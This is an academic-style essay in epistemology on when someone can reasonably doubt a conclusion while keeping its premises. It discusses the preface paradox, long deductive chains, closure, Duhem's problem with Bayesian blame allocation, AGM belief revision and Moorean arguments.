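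This account seems less convincing for a conversation that Cohen describes. His son asks whether a table is red, and Cohen answers that he can see that it is. The boy then asks whether his father knows that it isn't a white table under red lights. Cohen is sure that his son wouldn't be satisfied if he replied that the table is red and therefore isn't white under red lights. Pryor agrees that this reply is unsatisfying, but says this is because it lacks persuasive power. Cohen insists, however, that the boy is only considering the possibility of red lights. If so, the boy has no real doubt to keep him from accepting the argument, and nobody has persuaded him that his eyes are useless. Davies's distinction between deciding what to believe and settling a question fits the case better. The boy has asked whether the lights are deceptive, so his father can't settle that question by trusting how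 the table looks.

### Whether doubters are resisting the evidence

In *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence*, Mona Simion argues that Pryor concedes too much to people with baseless doubts. Justification makes it permissible to believe something, and a defeater makes it impermissible. A doubt with nothing in its favour can't do that. It may explain why a person ignores good evidence, just as a desire for a purse may explain a theft, but the desire, however strong, doesn't help make the theft permissible. In her view, someone who rejects "Here is a hand" because of a groundless doubt about the material world is resisting evidence they ought to accept.

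Pryor could reply that it would be incoherent to accept the premise while doubting the conclusion, but as Simion points out, giving up the doubt would restore coherence just as well. She then considers whether the doubt might take priority because it came first, and argues against this with three cases adapted from Jessica Brown:

- Two reliable people speak to you at the same moment, one telling you that a claim is true and the other that it is false.
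- The second person speaks a little later, and you form no belief in the meantime.
- The second person speaks a little later, and you have already come to believe the first.

You clearly ought to suspend judgment in the first two cases. Simion argues that you ought to in the third as well, because your evidence is the same and the delay is no longer than in the second. Adopting a belief before you get evidence against it doesn't entitle you to dismiss that evidence, so a sceptic can't dismiss the evidence of her senses just because she doubted the material world before she looked at her hand.

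The cases support this conclusion, but Pryor doesn't need to deny it. He claims that having the doubt conflicts with believing the premise on the newer evidence, not that an older doubt outweighs that evidence. He also blames the doubter for a doubt she shouldn't have. Both philosophers can therefore advise her to drop the doubt and believe that she has a hand. The cases also don't test baseless doubt directly, since the evidence on both sides is good in each of them.

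Pryor and Simion still disagree about someone who keeps her doubt and believes the premise anyway. Suppose a woman believes, for no reason, that the walls of a friend's studio are white and that red lights are shining on them. When she arrives, she sees a wall that looks red and comes to believe it is red, without changing her mind about the lights. On Pryor's view, her new belief is irrational and therefore unjustified, despite the good evidence for it. On Simion's view, a groundless belief about the lights can't make it impermissible to believe what the evidence supports.

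Simion accepts that a belief like this woman's seems wrong, and that a sceptic seems more reasonable than a wishful thinker. To explain this, she appeals to contrary-to-duty obligations, which people have when they are failing to meet another obligation. For example, someone who has promised to come to dinner ought to come, but if he isn't going to, he ought at least to ring and say so. Similarly, a sceptic ought not to suspend judgment about the material world, but given that she does, there is something right about her suspending judgment about her hand.

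This brings Simion's position close to Pryor's. They differ over whether one may ever keep believing the premise while holding a baseless doubt, but neither thinks that such a doubt is evidence against the premise. I think Pryor's distinction better describes the woman in the studio. Her evidence that the wall is red hasn't changed, but she can't sensibly rely on the wall's colour while she believes that the lighting is misleading. She has reason to resolve this conflict, but no good reason to do so by doubting that the wall is red.

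## Doubting a conclusion while keeping every premise

The woman in the studio has no good reason for her doubt, so she should drop it. Other people have excellent reasons to doubt a conclusion and equally good reasons to believe each of its premises. If they can reasonably keep both the doubt and the beliefs, then doubting a conclusion doesn't always require doubting a premise.

### The preface paradox

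A historian has written a book that makes 300 claims. She has checked them all and believes each one. But reviewers found mistakes in every book she wrote before, so in the preface she apologises for the errors that surely remain. She sees that the 300 claims together entail that everything in the book is true, yet she doubts that conclusion. The logician David Makinson published a version of this puzzle in 1965.

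Her credences can be coherent. Suppose she gives each claim a credence of 0.99 and treats the claims as independent. Her credence that all of them are true is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The bound on uncertainty allows this, because 300 uncertainties of 0.01 add up to 3, and no uncertainty can be greater than 1. If mistakes tend to cluster, perhaps because she took many of the claims from one unreliable archive, her credence that the whole book is true should be higher than 0.05, but she still doesn't need to doubt any particular claim.

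Even if she learned for certain that at least one claim was false, but not which, her credence in each claim would barely change. The probability that any given claim is false would rise from 0.01 to 0.01/0.95, or about 0.0105. In a leaflet with two claims, the same news would reduce her credence in each to slightly less than one half.

The historian's attitudes do conflict with the popular principle that anyone who justifiably believes each of several claims has justification for believing their conjunction. If believing a claim requires only a high credence in it, such as 0.95 or more, she believes all 300 claims but not their conjunction. Schechter, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, accepts that such cases refute the principle. If the historian also believes that the book contains a mistake, her beliefs can't all be true, and the principle would imply that she has justification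 for believing a contradiction.

Martin Smith defends the principle in *Risky Belief*. He imagines inviting ten reliable people to a party, all of whom promise to come. If each is 90% likely to come, and they are independent, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten will. Opponents of the principle would advise him to believe of each guest that they will come, but not to believe that all ten will. Smith doubts that anyone could follow this advice. After checking the front door and then the back door, he believes that both are locked without making any further inference, and believing that ten guests are coming may likewise just be believing it of each. He would also have to avoid believing many smaller conjunctions, because any group of seven or more guests has a less than even chance of all turning up, and there are 176 such groups.

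Smith accepts that people don't always combine their beliefs. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel, but he never believed all three together. A book of 300 claims seems more like this than like a house with two doors. Smith agrees that an author can refrain from believing that everything in her book is true, and he leaves open that she may be entitled to refrain. He objects to telling her that she *must*. The historian needs only the entitlement, since she claims only that her doubt is reasonable. Even in the party case, the two beliefs seem to differ, since the host could happily bet at even odds on any one guest and refuse the same bet on all ten.

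Smith also compares beliefs to verdicts. A judge has convicted 100 people, each on evidence that made guilt 98% likely. If the cases are independent, there is about an 87% chance that she has convicted at least one innocent person, but she has done nobody an injustice, because the evidence in each case was overwhelming. This is a good reason not to criticise the historian for any of her 300 beliefs, but a weaker reason to let her believe their conjunction. The judge's colleagues could accept every one of her verdicts and still think it rash of her to announce on retiring that she had never convicted an innocent person.

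These arguments rely on a theory that distinguishes justification from high probability. In an example from Smith's *Between Probability and Certainty*, 100 people attend a concert for which the organisers sold only one ticket. Joe was there, so it is 99% likely that he got in without paying. Yet it wouldn't be odd if he turned out to be the one who paid. A witness who says she saw Joe climb the fence may be less than 99% reliable, but she would be wrong only if something out of the ordinary had happened, such as a lie or a mistake. Smith thinks that only evidence like her testimony justifies the belief that Joe is a gatecrasher.

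Smith's theory keeps the principle about conjunctions, but it implies, as he acknowledges, that people can sometimes be justified in believing things that are very unlikely on their evidence. Williamson (2009) similarly claims in *Probability and Danger* that in extreme cases people can know truths that were objectively improbable. Smith's theory also makes the lottery a weaker example than the preface. If the odds alone can't justify anyone in believing that a ticket will lose, then someone who doubts that every ticket will lose has no justified premises to keep. The historian's evidence comes from archives and eyewitnesses, so she does have justified premises. But it is hard to see why she should believe their conjunction when she reasonably gives it a credence of 0.05.

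### A long chain of small steps

The preface paradox needs many premises. If a valid argument has only one, its conclusion must, according to probability theory, be at least as probable as the premise. Schechter argues that a reasonable person can still believe a single premise and doubt what follows from it, if the reasoning that leads to the conclusion is long enough.

He describes someone who starts with one well-justified premise and performs a very long series of simple deductions, each starting from the result of the one before. She makes no mistakes, but she knows she is prone to them, and after so many steps she should think it likely that she has made one. With no other evidence for the final conclusion, she would be irresponsible to believe it.

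Suppose she performs each step correctly 99.9% of the time and her mistakes are independent. Her probability of completing 500 steps without a mistake is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. For 2,000 steps it is about 0.14. These figures slightly understate how confident she should be in her conclusion, since she might make a mistake and still reach a true conclusion by luck. But withholding belief seems reasonable after 500 steps, and believing the conclusion after 2,000 would be reckless. Her reasons for doubt have no bearing on the premise she started with, because a possible mistake in a later step isn't evidence about something she established before the first step.

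In Schechter's case, she doubts the conclusion without any special reason to question any single deduction. If someone had told her that she had taken a pill that makes people reason badly, by contrast, she would have a defeater for each deduction as she made it. Schechter concludes that she must lose justification a tiny amount at a time along the chain, even though each deduction is simple and correct. He traces the worry to David Hume, who observed that people can misapply the rules of mathematics even though the rules are certain.

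Schechter admits that his case doesn't fit easily into a probabilistic theory of belief. That theory treats people as certain of every entailment, however long it would take to verify. Someone who has just finished 500 deductions isn't certain that her premise entails her conclusion, and she would be wrong to claim that she is.

One objection is that evidence of fallibility may take away only the reasoner's justification for believing *that her conclusion is justified*, and not her justification for the conclusion itself. Similarly, Timothy Williamson says of the preface paradox that an author who knows each claim in her book also knows their conjunction, though she doesn't know that she knows it. Schechter answers with Adam Elga's example of a pilot who has calculated which way to turn, then discovers that she is flying high enough that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that causes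 errors in reasoning and that people often can't detect in themselves. Her brain is in fact working normally and her calculation is correct, but it would still be irresponsible to turn the plane without checking her calculation. A defender of Williamson's view could say that the pilot is justified but has an excuse for checking. That would explain only why she *may* check, though, and it seems that she *ought* to.

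The red lamps in the widget factory make a widget's red appearance a worse guide to its colour. The pilot's hypoxia, by contrast, gives her reason to think that she may have misjudged the connection between her premises and the correct heading, even though that connection is mathematical and hypoxia doesn't weaken it. Schechter calls this higher-order defeat.

Another objection appeals to David Lewis's argument that it is incoherent to distrust one's most basic methods, just as a consumer magazine can't sensibly recommend a toaster while telling readers to trust a rival magazine's reviews instead. Schechter finds the argument puzzling but thinks it is beside the point, because the long-distance reasoner can trust her rules completely and still suspect that she misapplied one when her attention wandered. This also keeps her doubt from spreading without limit. She can't check every check, and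 Schechter thinks she only needs to check as much as is reasonable for someone with her abilities.

Smith replies that Schechter conflates two kinds of risk, which Tang (2018) explains in *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure*. The first is the risk that a person's reasoning will produce some false belief or other. The second is the risk that it has produced a false belief, given that it produced this particular one. Someone who starts a series of 500 deductions runs a high risk of ending up with a false belief. But if she reaches a conclusion that her premise entails, that conclusion is no more likely to be false than the premise. Smith thinks that only the second kind of risk threatens knowledge.

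Tang supports this with the story of Beth, a brilliant logician. A rival has secretly had a chip put in Beth's brain that has a 90% chance of ruining any deduction she attempts. One morning the chip fails to switch on, and she reasons as well as ever. Tang holds that she knows her conclusion. She was lucky to reason well, but only in the way that an employee is lucky to overhear that his boss plans to fire him, and the employee does know that he is going to be fired.

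This is a good reply to Lasonen-Aarnio (2008). *Single Premise Deduction and Risk* argues that deduction from one premise also carries a risk, so closure for one premise and closure for many should be accepted or rejected together. That argument is about objective chance, and Beth's case suggests that a high chance of reasoning badly does no harm to someone who reasons well. The reply is less effective against Schechter, who is concerned with how confident a person should be that she has made a mistake. Beth has never heard of the chip. If someone told her about it, she could no longer trust her deduction, although the deduction would be as sound as before. The long-distance reasoner is in that position from the start. She can't reassure herself that her conclusion follows from her premise, because she is unsure whether it does.

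Tang accepts this and notes that Smith leaves the point unanswered. He defends closure for single premises by appealing to memory. Suppose that Sue deduces B from A, waits ten years, deduces C from B, and continues in this way for seventy years. By the end she has little justification for her conclusion, but perhaps she lost it all in the gaps, as her memory of earlier results faded, and none during the deductions. If the gaps last one second instead of ten years, she loses only a little in each, but enough gaps will have the same effect. Tang may be right that closure survives. But he disagrees with Schechter only about where the justification is lost, and he grants that Sue can reasonably believe A and doubt the final conclusion. Schechter's example therefore still shows that a person can keep a single premise and doubt what it entails.

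### Denying closure

The historian and the long-distance reasoner doubt their conclusions because small risks have added up. Dretske meant his zebra case to show that closure can fail even for one premise and one obvious step, and Robert Nozick reached the same view. On Nozick's theory, a person knows something only if she wouldn't have believed it had it been false. If the animals in the zoo had not been zebras, they would have been antelopes or something else the visitor would have recognised. If they had been mules in disguise, she would still have believed that they were not. So she can know that they are zebras without knowing that they aren't disguised mules. But Nozick's condition applies to knowledge, and people can reasonably believe many things they don't know.

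Dretske held that a person's evidence for a claim needs to rule out only the relevant alternatives, meaning those that might have been the case if the claim had been false. Smith points out that this may conflict with Dretske's view that whoever knows that P and Q are both true also knows Q. Suppose that P could easily have been false but Q could not. If the conjunction had been false, it would have been because P was false, so the ways in which Q could have been false are relevant to Q on its own but not to the conjunction. Someone's evidence might then rule out every relevant alternative to "snow is white and grass is green" without ruling out every relevant alternative to "grass is green".

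Denying closure also allows the visitor less doubt than it seems to. The bound for a single premise still applies, so she can't rationally remain confident that she is looking at zebras while seriously suspecting a trick. Dretske could still say that she should withhold belief about the disguise, however improbable it is, because her evidence doesn't bear on it.

Audi gives an example in which the conclusion does sound doubtful. He has added up a column of figures, checked his work and reached the right total. His wife is better at arithmetic and sometimes corrects him. His premise is that this is the sum. It seems to follow that if his wife says this is not the sum, she is wrong. Audi thinks he may be justified in believing the premise but not this conclusion, because if she did disagree with him, she would probably be right.

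Richard Feldman, defending closure in 1995, replied that Audi is justified in believing the conditional that his sum entails, but would lose that justification if his wife disagreed. The reply depends on what the conditional means. It could mean "either she doesn't deny that this is the sum, or she is wrong", which follows from the premise because if the total is right, she is wrong to deny it. It could also express how likely she is to be wrong if she denies it, which is a different claim.

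Some invented figures bring out the difference. Suppose Audi's credence that his total is right is 0.9. If it is right, there is a 2% chance that his wife will deny it, and if it is wrong, there is a 95% chance that she will. Then:

P(she denies it and he is right) = 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018

P(she denies it and he is wrong) = 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095

The "either … or" claim is false only if she denies the total and he is wrong, so its probability is 1 − 0.095, or 0.905. This is slightly higher than his credence in the premise, and it could not be lower than that credence whatever the figures were. The probability that he is right, given that she denies the total, is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.095), or about 0.16.

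Audi's example therefore supports closure denial only if we switch between the two meanings of the conditional. On the "either … or" reading, the conclusion follows but there is no reason to doubt it. On the other reading, the conclusion is very doubtful but doesn't follow, so someone certain of that reading could reasonably keep the premise while doubting the conclusion.

Audi is right, however, that he can't keep the conditional and use it against his wife later. Most of its probability comes from the likelihood that she won't disagree. Once she disagrees, his credence in the total should drop from 0.9 to 0.16, and his credence that she is wrong should drop with it. Her disagreement is new evidence against his premise, so he can no longer rely on it.

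### Arguments with no visible flaw

People also reject conclusions when they can't say what is wrong with the argument. Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that nobody can cross a room. He reasoned that you must first cross half of it, then half of what remains, and so on for ever, and that nobody can complete infinitely many stages. A modern diagnosis, based on mathematics, is that the times taken by the stages can add up to a finite total, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on add up to 1. Zeno's listeners could reasonably reject his conclusion without this explanation, which came about two thousand years later.

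We can measure the doubt that such a listener must place somewhere by adding a term to the uncertainty bound. Let V be the claim that the argument is valid, so that its premises really do guarantee its conclusion. If the premises are true and V is true, the conclusion must be true as well. V therefore works like one more premise:

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ) + u(V)

Standard probability theory gives every truth of logic a probability of 1, so it can't represent doubt about whether a valid argument is valid. In the extended bound, V therefore has to be an ordinary claim that a person could be wrong about, such as "I haven't missed a gap in this reasoning".

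Suppose someone has a credence of 0.98 in each of an argument's five premises and 0.05 in its conclusion. Her uncertainty about the conclusion is 0.95, and the premises account for at most 0.10 of it. At least 0.85 must come from doubt about the inference, so her credence that the argument is valid can be no higher than 0.15. She can keep every premise only if she is fairly sure the reasoning contains a mistake, even though she can't find it. Schechter's reasoner is in a milder version of this situation. If her credence is 0.99 in her premise and 0.61 in her conclusion, her uncertainty about the steps between them must be at least 0.38.

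A credence of 0.15 may be reasonable if the argument is long and subtle, or if it uses a word like "infinite" that could easily change its meaning halfway, but not if the argument is short and has an obviously valid form. If she is almost certain that the inference is valid, she has to divide nearly all of the 0.95 among the five premises. If she divides it equally, she still has a credence of about 0.81 in each, which is far from doubt. Suppose that Zeno's listener is certain he can cross a room and finds only two premises in the argument, that crossing a room takes infinitely many stages and that nobody can complete infinitely many stages. He can reject the conclusion without knowing which premise is false, but unless he questions the inference, he can't give both premises a credence above one half, so he can't be confident of both.

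The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends this kind of resistance in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that a person can know that an argument is misleading even if she has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't see a flaw. For him, being open-minded towards an argument involves being willing to lose confidence in one's own view in exactly these circumstances. So if she knows that the argument is misleading, she shouldn't be open-minded towards it. Fantl thinks amateurs are often in this position, because a person who knows little about a subject should expect to be unable to refute clever arguments about it, whether or not they are sound.

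Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, reaches a similar view from experience. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. In a lightly edited repost of the essay, Alexander recalls that he nodded along and only realised hours later that this would be a terrible idea. He is confident that he could out-argue most people without much education on either side of a question, and so could make them believe almost anything if they believed whatever they couldn't refute. He suggests that refusing to believe every argument one can't refute may just be a form of compartmentalisation, the habit of keeping some beliefs from affecting others, and that this habit can be good.

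One objection to doubting a conclusion while keeping every premise is that it gives people permission to ignore good arguments. Anyone who dislikes a conclusion can say there must be a mistake somewhere and keep believing what they did before. If mathematicians had responded this way to Peano's space-filling curve, they would have gone on believing something false.

How far an argument should move someone depends on how well she detects bad arguments. Suppose her credence in a conclusion is 0.05 before she hears the argument, and that an argument for a true conclusion has a 90% chance of seeming flawless to her. If she is an amateur facing a skilled persuader, an argument for a false conclusion might have a 60% chance of seeming flawless too. Finding no flaw should then multiply her odds for the conclusion by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, raising her credence from 0.05 to about 0.07. If she is an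 expert, she might have only a 5% chance of missing the flaw in an argument for a false conclusion. Finding no flaw should then multiply her odds by 18, raising her credence to about 0.49.

The same argument can therefore be almost worthless to an amateur and compelling to an expert, even if neither can find a flaw in it. So the permission Fantl and Alexander give to doubt the conclusion covers people only while their failure to find a mistake is weak evidence that there is none. An amateur who dismisses clever arguments against her politics because clever arguments are easy to make should be just as unimpressed by clever arguments in its favour. She also can't use this permission to avoid the question forever, because she could ask people with better judgement whether they can find the flaw. If many competent people with a motive to find one have tried and failed, her own lack of expertise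 is no longer a good reason to assume that it exists.

Peano's colleagues had little excuse for doubting his conclusion while accepting every premise. They were experts, his construction was explicit, and they could check it one step at a time. They might at first have doubted the conclusion because they suspected an error in the inference, but each check that found none made that suspicion harder to justify.

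## Which premise should be doubted

Someone who doubts a conclusion but can't fault the inference has to be less sure of some premise, and coherence doesn't determine which one. Scientists face the same problem when an experiment contradicts a prediction, and much of the best thinking about it comes from the philosophy of science.

### Duhem's problem

The French physicist and philosopher of science Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment can test a physical hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction from it, a physicist also needs assumptions about her instruments, the surroundings and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, at least one of these claims is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

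The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one of Duhem's examples. The theory that light consists of fast-moving particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. The physicist Foucault found the reverse, and some of his contemporaries thought he had refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that the prediction also relied on assumptions about how air and water act on the particles. Physicists who cared enough about the theory could have changed those assumptions and built a system of optics that agreed with the experiment.

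It can be sensible to protect a theory in this way. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers then tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and proposed a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun. There is no such planet, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

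Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the effects on the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel. Duhem trusted the "good sense" of scientists to decide when to give up a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is little help, since astronomers with the same good sense were right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury.

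Duhem raised the problem only for physics. W. V. O. Quine extended it to everything people believe, though Gillies treats the two men's claims as distinct theses. In Quine's example, someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street sees none where she expects them. She could conclude that she was wrong about the houses, but she could also decide that she is on another street, that she has forgotten what brick looks like, or that she is hallucinating. Quine's point was that each of these responses would make her beliefs fit her experience again, though he didn't think them equally reasonable.

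### Dividing the blame by probability

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling proposed using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating credences on evidence, to work out how much to doubt each premise when a prediction fails. Suppose a scientist gives a hypothesis H a credence of 0.9 and an auxiliary assumption A a credence of 0.6, and regards them as independent. Together H and A entail a prediction that turns out to be false.

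Before the experiment, her credence is 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6) that H and A are both true, 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4) that only H is true, 0.06 that only A is true, and 0.04 that neither is. The failed prediction rules out the first possibility. If the failure was equally likely under each of the other three, she keeps their proportions and divides each by their total, 0.46. Her credence in H falls from 0.9 to about 0.78 (0.36/0.46), and her credence in A falls from 0.6 to about 0.13 (0.06/0.46).

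The auxiliary takes most of the blame, but not because of anything specific the experiment revealed about it. "Only H is true" was six times as probable as "only A is true" beforehand, and it still is. The division changes if one of the three possibilities makes the failure more or less likely than the others do:

| What is true | Before | After, with equal likelihoods | After, if the failure is 50 times *less* likely when only A is true | After, if it is 50 times *more* likely when only A is true |
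|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and A | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only H | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.897 | 0.11 |
| Only A | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.003 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The fourth column contains Dorling's own figures, which Mayo (1997) works through in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*. Dorling's example was a mismatch between the moon's observed acceleration and the value that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. H was the relevant part of that theory, and A was the assumption that friction from the tides was too weak to matter. Dorling supposed that astronomers knew of no plausible rival to Newton's theory that would lead them to expect the observed value if A were true. The probability of H then barely falls, and A is almost certainly false.

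In the last column, a rival to H predicts the result that H got wrong. Nearly all the doubt now falls on H, although it started with a credence of 0.9, and A becomes more credible than before. Mercury's orbit eventually became such a case, because general relativity explained it without another planet. With these starting credences, H and A end up equally credible if the failure is six times as likely when only A is true as under either of the other two possibilities.

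The same method applies when someone merely doubts the conclusion. Suppose she thinks it is true only if both H and A are true, and her credence in it falls from 0.54 to 0.2. Jeffrey's rule then gives her a credence of about 0.83 in H and 0.30 in A, so she has reason to doubt the auxiliary, A, but not the hypothesis, H.

Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, objects that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think that Duhem's problem can't be solved. They would hardly grant Dorling his factor of 50. Strevens isolates one part of the evidence's effect, namely what H loses simply because H and A can't both be true:

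new P(H) = P(H) × (1 − P(A|H)) / (1 − P(A|H) × P(H))

For the scientist's credences, this is 0.9 × 0.4/0.46, or 0.78, the same as when the likelihoods were equal. She can use the formula without estimating how likely the failure would be if H were false. It also implies that H loses a smaller share of its credence if H was more probable at the start, and a larger share if A was.

The starting credences still matter a great deal. Mayo points out that if we swap them, the blame falls on H instead. Someone who begins with 0.6 for H and 0.9 for A ends with 0.13 for H and 0.78 for A. She also thinks 0.9 is hard to justify for a scientific theory, because it leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including those nobody has thought of. To get the factor of 50, we also have to imagine what odds a scientist would have given on the moon's exact acceleration before anyone had measured it.

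Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which credences the scientist should start with. But it does show that two people who blame different premises may have started with different credences in those premises, or may disagree about how well each possible error would explain the failure. They can look for evidence on either point.

### Giving up the least entrenched belief

The best-known formal theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of claims, without probabilities, that includes everything those claims entail. If she withholds judgment about a conclusion, she has to remove it from the set, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer entail it. If she disbelieves it, she also adds its negation. Either way, she should keep as many of her other beliefs as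 she reasonably can.

A person who gives up a conclusion can often choose which premise to give up with it. Gärdenfors and Makinson therefore ranked beliefs by entrenchment, which is roughly how reluctant the person is to give each one up. If she can no longer believe two premises together, she gives up the less entrenched one, or both if they are equally entrenched. A claim must be at least as entrenched as anything that entails it. For example, "this animal is a mammal" must be at least as entrenched as "this animal is a zebra", because she can't give up the first and still believe the second.

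"A and B" is as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two claims, but it can have a lower credence than either. If A and B are independent and each has a credence of 0.9, "A and B" has a credence of 0.81. AGM therefore can't describe the historian who believes each claim in her book but doubts that they are all true.

The ordering also doesn't reflect how well each possible error would explain a failed prediction. If H is more entrenched than A, the scientist gives up A, even when a rival to H predicted the result exactly. A defender of AGM can reply that learning about the rival should change the ordering. That is reasonable, but then the scientist has to decide whether H or A is at fault before she can apply the rule.

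So it matters where entrenchment comes from. AGM takes the ordering as given. Gärdenfors suggested that beliefs are more entrenched when they are more useful in inquiry and deliberation, so that a law that explains many things outranks an isolated fact. Quine similarly held that people resolve conflicts by changing as few beliefs as possible, starting with the least central ones, and that they also value simplicity and scope. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, on his view, a central belief seems to be just one that people are unwilling to revise. Similarly, we can work out a person's AGM ordering from what she would give up in each possible conflict. If that is all entrenchment is, she follows the rule by doing what she was going to do anyway. The rule becomes useful advice if the ordering reflects how much evidence she has for each belief and how much each belief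 explains.

### The Moorean reversal

Moore used his confidence in common sense to reject other philosophers' premises. He attributed to Bertrand Russell a sceptical argument that relied on four assumptions. Moore answered that he was more certain of knowing he was holding a pencil than of any one of the assumptions, "let alone all four".

McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, gives the general form of this reply. A philosopher argues for a surprising thesis, R, which conflicts with a common-sense claim, M:

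- If R is true, M is false.
- M is true.
- Therefore, R is false.

Anyone who accepts this argument and sees that the philosopher's premises entail R must conclude that one of those premises is false. McPherson notes that philosophers usually rebut an argument by finding its mistake, whereas Moore shows at most that the philosopher's argument contains a mistake. Like Duhem's physicist, he does not know which assumption is wrong.

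Thomas Kelly (2005) argues that a Moorean argument is good just in case it is more reasonable to keep the common-sense claim than to accept all the sceptic's premises together. Each premise can be more credible than the common-sense claim even when the premises together are less credible. Suppose someone gives the common-sense claim M a credence of 0.9 and each of four independent premises 0.95, so that the four together have a credence of about 0.81. She then discovers that M and the four premises can't all be true. If she treats M as independent of the premises and applies the equal-likelihood calculation, M falls to about 0.63 and the four premises together fall to about 0.31. Kelly's rule therefore favours M, though she can still give each individual premise about 0.81. Moore said he was more certain about his pencil than about each of Russell's assumptions, but he didn't need to be.

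Kelly calls his own rule "close to trivial", and it doesn't explain what makes one option more reasonable than another. He relies on John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium for that. People using it start with the judgments they hold steadily when they are calm and have nothing at stake, look for principles that explain those judgments, and adjust both until they fit together.

McPherson replies that people may adjust their beliefs irrationally. Many commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting a run of reds at roulette to make black more likely, and some might still endorse it after hearing every argument against it. The method could instead rely on how people *ought* to adjust their beliefs, but then it would offer little advice beyond following their evidence.

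His own explanation is that people often have indirect evidence about which of two claims has better support. Two friends add up their shares of a restaurant bill and get different results. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can accept her figure without finding the other's mistake. McPherson suggests five kinds of indirect evidence for comparing a common-sense claim with a philosophical thesis:

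- how confident people are in each
- whether anyone besides philosophers accepts the thesis
- how many beliefs, and how many different kinds of belief, the thesis would require people to change
- how well each fits with the best examples of inquiry, such as science
- whether there is a credible explanation of why people would believe the common-sense claim even if it were false.

"I have hands" does very well against scepticism about the material world. People are extremely confident of it, and hardly anyone except philosophers and mystics doubts that the material world exists. Giving up that belief would upset nearly everything else people believe, including most of science. McPherson thinks neither side has a clear advantage on the fifth test. A demon might be deceiving everyone, but nobody has any specific evidence that one is.

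Common sense should sometimes yield to an argument against it. Someone who first hears that a brick is mostly empty space might rap it with his knuckles and conclude that physics is wrong. He would be very confident, but accepting the physics would require him to change only his beliefs about solidity, and physics has a better record than common sense. We can also explain his mistake as confusing being solid with having no visible holes. Before there was any evidence for modern physics, though, the same rap might have been a good answer to a flimsy metaphysical argument. McPherson concludes that no claim is immune to revision just because it is common sense, and that the strength of such a claim always depends on the argument against it.

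### Moorean arguments in ethics

Some philosophers use the same strategy against error theory, the view that moral claims purport to describe moral facts but there are no such facts. They argue that if error theory were true, torturing innocent children for fun would not be wrong, but that it is wrong, so error theory is false.

McPherson agrees that people are very confident of the second premise, but he thinks the argument is much weaker than Moore's. Many people who have never studied philosophy regard accepting something like error theory as simply being realistic about the world. Accepting it would change all their moral beliefs but barely affect their trust in their senses, induction and physics.

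McPherson is most concerned about the many ways of explaining moral beliefs without supposing that they are true. John Mackie, an error theorist, argued that moral judgments reflect people's ways of life, and widely shared judgments might just reflect what those ways of life have in common. Experiments have found that disgust affects moral judgment. Self-interest does too, as when a fierce union leader changes his views after a promotion to management. Gilbert Harman suggested that people think harming others is worse than failing to help them because the rich and the poor reached a tacit compromise. Everyone gains from a ban on harm, but a strict duty to help would cost the rich a great deal. McPherson doesn't claim that any of these explanations is correct, only that enough of them are credible to weaken the argument.

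He compares it with an argument about tables. Some metaphysicians hold that only things without parts exist. Pointing to a table whose legs come off seems a poor reply, because these metaphysicians can say that there are partless things "arranged table-wise" and keep nearly everything else people believe about tables. Perhaps people are confident only that there is a table there *rather than nothing*. Similarly, they may be confident only that torture is wrong *rather than fine*, or that it is wrong if anything is.

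This comparison is questionable because the metaphysicians' substitute lets people go on using tables as before, while it's less clear what could replace the belief that torture is wrong. McPherson can answer that error theory denies only moral facts, and that people could still have other reasons not to torture. He also reports that some philosophers think the reply about tables succeeds, and admits that if they are right, Moorean arguments in ethics have better prospects. Even on his own view, Moorean arguments can defeat weak arguments for error theory, and there are other ways to answer the strong ones.

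### Reasonable confidence and stubbornness

A committed believer in astrology can also reason like Moore. He is surer of his horoscope than of any argument against it, and giving up astrology would mean rejecting all his astrological beliefs. McPherson uses this case to show that neither being surer of a belief nor having to reject many others along with it is enough to justify a Moorean argument. The believer's confidence doesn't come from good evidence, so it is little evidence that astrology is true.

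Psychologists commonly regard resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in human reasoning, but the discovery of Neptune shows that it can be productive (Gershman, 2019). One difference between productive and flawed resistance is whether people test the alternative explanation they propose. Astronomers who proposed an unseen planet could search for it. They found Neptune, and their failure to find Vulcan was a reason to look for another explanation of Mercury's orbit.

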